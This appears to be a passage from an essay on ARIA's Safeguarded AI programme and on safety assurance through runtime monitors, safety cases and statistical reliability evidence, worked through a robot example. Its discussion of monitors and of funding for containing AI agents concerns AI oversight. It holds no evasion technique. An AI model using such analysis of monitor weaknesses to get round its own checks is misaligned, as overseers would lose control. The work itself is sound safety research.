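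By May 2026, ARIA had also cancelled the planned second phase for physical systems. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this to rapid progress that had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The demonstration was meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service, an aim that depended partly on powerful AI not being openly available. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director. In her thesis, she judges that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely".

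| Aim in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A common language for world models, specifications and proofs | continues with a larger budget |
| AI systems trained to build world models and find proofs | cancelled in November 2025 |
| Monitoring of the world model during operation | still planned, as "defense-in-depth" |
| A gatekeeper for a physical system such as a grid | second phase cancelled, first-phase projects run to completion |
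| Agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | no longer the main route to impact |

HASH's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the company's continued investment in the question of how AI can help to build world models. ARIA's stated reasons for changing course concern the speed of AI progress, so the change does not show that useful world models are impossible, but it does leave the critics without the demonstration they asked for.

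Ammann still lists physical systems as a later application. She describes certifying the combined behaviour of a "main controller, runtime monitor, and backup controller". That would be an end-to-end guarantee, but the thesis does not specify which world model the certificate would use after the monitor rejects the first one.

The programme currently focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, opened the new line of funding. ARIA asked applicants for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". It has since backed eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. The projects' targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

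Those assumptions are also a world model, but a much smaller one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model for a program that translates code consists of limits on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Even such a model can omit something important, and they note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

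## Whether the monitor removes the condition or moves it

A certificate for a controller, monitor and fallback together would still depend on assumptions about the world. For a robot with a betting monitor, there are at least five:

1. *The sensors are honest.* Wrong readings can hide a wrong model, and readings usually pass through software before they reach the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a fatal accident in 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software's classification kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", so the car never established her path.
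2. *The monitor can detect the model's failure by the deadline.* Any bound on missed detections covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has analysed.
3. *Harm cannot come too quickly.* Somebody has to justify a limit on how fast the robot can get from an ordinary state to an accident.
4. *The fallback works in the actual environment.* A car's fallback might be automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.
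5. *The monitor's program is correct.* This is the only one of the five that formal verification can largely settle.

The monitor that raises its alarm on cell 3 does not require the second assumption, because the robot has to cross that cell before it reaches the drop. The monitor still requires the other four assumptions.

### Where the justifications end

On one view, the monitor only moves the condition. Suppose the engineer claims that locked wheels will hold the robot because the wind's force will stay below a limit she takes from thirty years of weather records. The records support that limit only if the coming years resemble the past thirty. She can keep giving reasons, but eventually she has to judge that some claim is good enough.

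*Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) explains why better proofs do not solve this problem. A *safety case* is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. *Logic doubt* is doubt about whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and *epistemic doubt* is doubt about whether the premises are accurate and complete. Rushby thinks automated theorem provers could largely eliminate logic doubt. But he also cites a formally correct proof of the existence of God, which will make most readers examine the premises closely. In a safety case, some premises rest on a rule he calls "because an expert says so". Rushby's 2016 talk slides conclude that such a case "cannot expect to prove its claim", because our knowledge of the world is incomplete and may be wrong.

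Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". They suggest protecting complex monitors with simpler ones until the last is simple enough to justify by conventional engineering. Ma and colleagues propose checking several premises during operation, including whether the observations are recent, the world model applies and a backup is feasible. A separate filter then accepts, changes or rejects the proposed action. This filter has its own assumptions, so Ma and colleagues keep their safety conclusions conditional on the dynamics, the state estimates, the uncertainty bounds and the operating conditions.

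This argument does rule out an unconditional guarantee, since adding monitors never removes the last empirical premise. But it applies to every claim about the physical world, including the claim that a bridge will hold. The engineer therefore can't use it to decide whether her robot is safer with a monitor, and has to compare the premises she relies on with and without one.

### The robot's assumptions before and after

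The next table compares the original proof for the robot ten cells from the drop with the design that raises an alarm on cell 3 and then locks the wheels.

| Assumption | Does the proof alone need it? | Does the design with the alarm need it? |
|---|---|---|
| No move slips with probability above 0.25 | yes | only to limit false alarms |
| The robot moves at most one cell at a time | yes | a weaker version is enough |
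| The drop is the only danger | yes | yes |
| The position readings are accurate | no | a weaker version is enough |
| Locked wheels hold the robot | no | yes |
| The monitor's program is correct | no | yes |

The monitor removes one assumption and adds three. The proof alone needs no position readings, because the robot always tries to move left. Adding the monitor is therefore justified only if the new assumptions are weaker than the one it removes or easier to check.

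The monitor's assumptions about its sensors are easier to check than the world model. Detecting a small error in the model's slip probability takes thousands of moves, whereas a second position sensor can reveal a large error in the first with a single reading.

The new assumptions also leave room for error. Suppose a reading can be wrong by up to e cells and the robot can travel up to s cells between readings. If there has been no alarm, the last reading was cell 2 or lower, so the robot was on cell 2 + e or lower. By the next reading it is on cell 2 + e + s at most, so it cannot reach cell 10 without an earlier alarm if e + s is at most 7. The sensor could be wrong by three cells and a gust could carry the robot four cells at once, as long as the fallback could still stop it on cell 9. The original proof has no such margin. If one slip in ten carried the robot two cells instead of one,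 its risk without a monitor would be at least three and a half times the proved 0.000017.

Rushby makes a similar point about a car's brakes. A simulation model gives the exact deceleration in any circumstances, but a safety case may need only the maximum stopping distance. He argues that it should be easier to resolve doubts about one simple limit than about all the equations behind a simulation. He therefore recommends writing the models in safety cases as sets of limits.

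#### Either set of assumptions is enough

The original proof remains useful after the engineer adds the alarm. If the slip assumption is true, the robot is very unlikely to reach the drop even with a broken position sensor, as long as the fallback can't cause harm itself. If the slip assumption is false, the alarm and the locked wheels still protect the robot if their own assumptions are true. The robot is in serious danger only if both sets of assumptions fail, so the combined design relies on weaker assumptions than either part alone.

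Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the slip assumption is false and a 3% chance that at least one of the alarm's assumptions is false. The chance that both sets fail is then at most 3%. It would be 0.3% if the failures were independent, but they probably aren't, because a storm that makes the robot slip more often may also push it while its wheels are locked. Both sets also include the assumption that the drop is the only danger.

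#### When the monitor needs machine learning

This advantage depends on a monitor that needs only simple observations. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe while it stays inside a given part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back.

A self-driving car is much harder to monitor because its monitor needs the positions of other road users. Detecting them usually requires machine learning, and nobody yet knows how to justify strong confidence in the results. The assumption that the monitor perceives the road correctly may then be as doubtful as the assumption it was meant to replace. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car that fails to detect white trucks against clouds, so all its predictions seem correct until it hits one.

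Sometimes the designer can change the task instead. A shuttle bus on its own track does not need to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles the way a bus in traffic does.

### How small a probability testing can support

The engineer can also accept that an assumption may fail with some probability p and look for evidence that p is small. The most direct evidence is a long record without failures.

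Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this is below 5%, the record counts against that value at the 95% confidence level. The upper limit on p therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the limit is p ≈ 3/n.

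A thousand trials without a failure show only that p is below about 0.3%. Showing that p is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure, which is 95 years of operation if each trial is a one-second move and more than 340,000 years if each takes an hour.

Two papers from 1993 made this point about safety-critical software. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a program that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

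They mention one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, all the tests would take only about 16 days. This does not help much with a world model, because engineers cannot speed up the real processes it describes, such as the weather. Engineers could speed up a simulation of the weather, but the simulation is itself a world model.

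Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without a failure after t₀ such hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Someone who has seen a thousand good hours should put the probability of another thousand at only 50%. If she wants even odds of a million good hours but can test for only a thousand, she essentially has to believe before testing starts that the million hours will be good.

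#### The record of earlier models

Perhaps the engineer can rely on the method she used to build her world model. Littlewood and Strigini consider a software development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. If nothing else is known about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The same formula applies to world models. If 20 earlier models from the same method were all correct, the next one is wrong with probability 1/22, or about 4.5%. The error sum used a p of 1%, which would require 98 earlier models, all correct. Littlewood and Strigini say even these estimates are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from its predecessors in some important way.

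#### Records from different conditions

All these calculations assume that the failure probability stays the same. Butler and Finelli note that a changing probability would require even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini add that tests in one environment do not show how reliable a program will be in another. The robot's engineer would therefore learn very little about its reliability in a storm from three billion moves in calm weather.

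Bensalem and colleagues consider deterministic guarantees infeasible for systems with learned components, because their environments are too uncertain. They aim instead to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the component's error probability is at most ε. This probability is defined over the distribution of inputs that the system meets in operation. If that distribution changes, the bound no longer applies, so a statistical guarantee also depends on an assumption about the environment.

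### Combining a proof with experience

Civil aviation nevertheless aims for fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that aircraft safety records justify confidence in the industry's methods. Engineers start with proofs, reviews and other design evidence, which give them reason to believe that a system has no dangerous faults. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this prior confidence with a record of operation without failures. It is conservative because it assumes the worst about everything the prior confidence does not cover.

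For example, the engineer might calculate from the robot's top speed and the strongest expected wind that it can never travel more than seven cells between readings. Suppose she is 95% confident in this calculation. If it is right, such a jump will never happen. If it is wrong, jumps happen at some constant but unknown rate. Let u be the probability of n hours without a jump in that case. By Bayes' rule, after n hours without a jump, the probability of a jump in the next m hours is

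0.05 · (u − u^(1 + m/n)) / (0.95 + 0.05 · u).

She doesn't know u, so she uses the value that makes this probability largest. For m = 10n, that value is about 0.79, and the probability of a jump is 3.6%. The table compares her results with those of an observer who starts from ignorance:

| Period after n hours without a failure | Probability of failure, starting from ignorance | Highest probability of failure, with 95% prior confidence |
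|---|---|---|
| n/10 hours | 9% | 0.2% |
| n hours | 50% | 1.3% |
| 10n hours | 91% | 3.6% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the last row's factor of ten. After 10,000 test hours without a failure, engineers can expect another 100,000 failure-free hours, which may be enough for the first year of a small fleet. If that year also passes without a failure, its record supports operating a larger fleet the next year. The first aircraft can therefore fly without a billion hours of prior testing.

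#### How much the prior contributes

The engineer was 95% confident that there would never be a jump, and n hours of operation without one raise her confidence that there will be none in the next 10n hours to only 96.4%. The record is more useful for predicting short periods. In the worst case, the probability of a failure in the next hour is about 0.019/n, compared with about 1/n for somebody who starts from ignorance. Reducing that probability to one in a billion therefore takes her about 19 million hours instead of a billion, and would take 3.7 million if her prior confidence were 99%.

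The result therefore depends heavily on the prior confidence, and the engineer has to justify that number. The method makes good use of expert judgement but cannot replace it, because her calculation may be correct and still use too low a limit on the wind.

The prior must also be believable for the particular assumption. Nobody should be 95% confident that a robot slips with probability exactly 0.25, but it may be reasonable to be that confident that the probability is at most 0.35. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with machine-learning components may be ineligible for the method, because nobody understands such components well enough to justify strong prior confidence. A world model learned by a neural network raises the same difficulty.

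Finally, the record counts as evidence only if the position sensor can detect jumps.

### What each kind of assumption allows

How much the engineer can claim depends on the kind of assumption:

| Kind of assumption | Example | What the engineer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| A limit that she can check with a margin to spare | the error of the position sensor, with a second sensor to compare | the monitor replaces a doubtful premise with a better one |
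| A fixed property of a simple design | the correctness of the monitor's program | a very small p, if a proof justifies the prior and operation adds to it |
| A frequency that the environment determines | how often the wind rises | a p of about 3/n, while conditions stay the same |
| The completeness of a list | the drop is the only danger | an expert judgement |

The third kind includes the slip probability that the original proof relied on. The alarm on cell 3 is valuable because it makes safety depend less on that probability and more on assumptions of the first two kinds. Whether locked wheels hold depends partly on a fixed property and partly on how strong the wind can get, so the engineer needs separate evidence for each.

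The objection that a monitor only moves the condition is strongest when the condition is that a list is complete. Rushby expects it to be much harder to show that engineers have identified all the hazards than to show that what they know is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby say that stating the assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering a system. According to Rushby, every software-related incident in commercial aircraft began with faulty requirements for the whole system, or with a mismatch between those and the requirements for the software. In such cases the program can meet its own requirements, and a proof that it does would not have prevented the incident.
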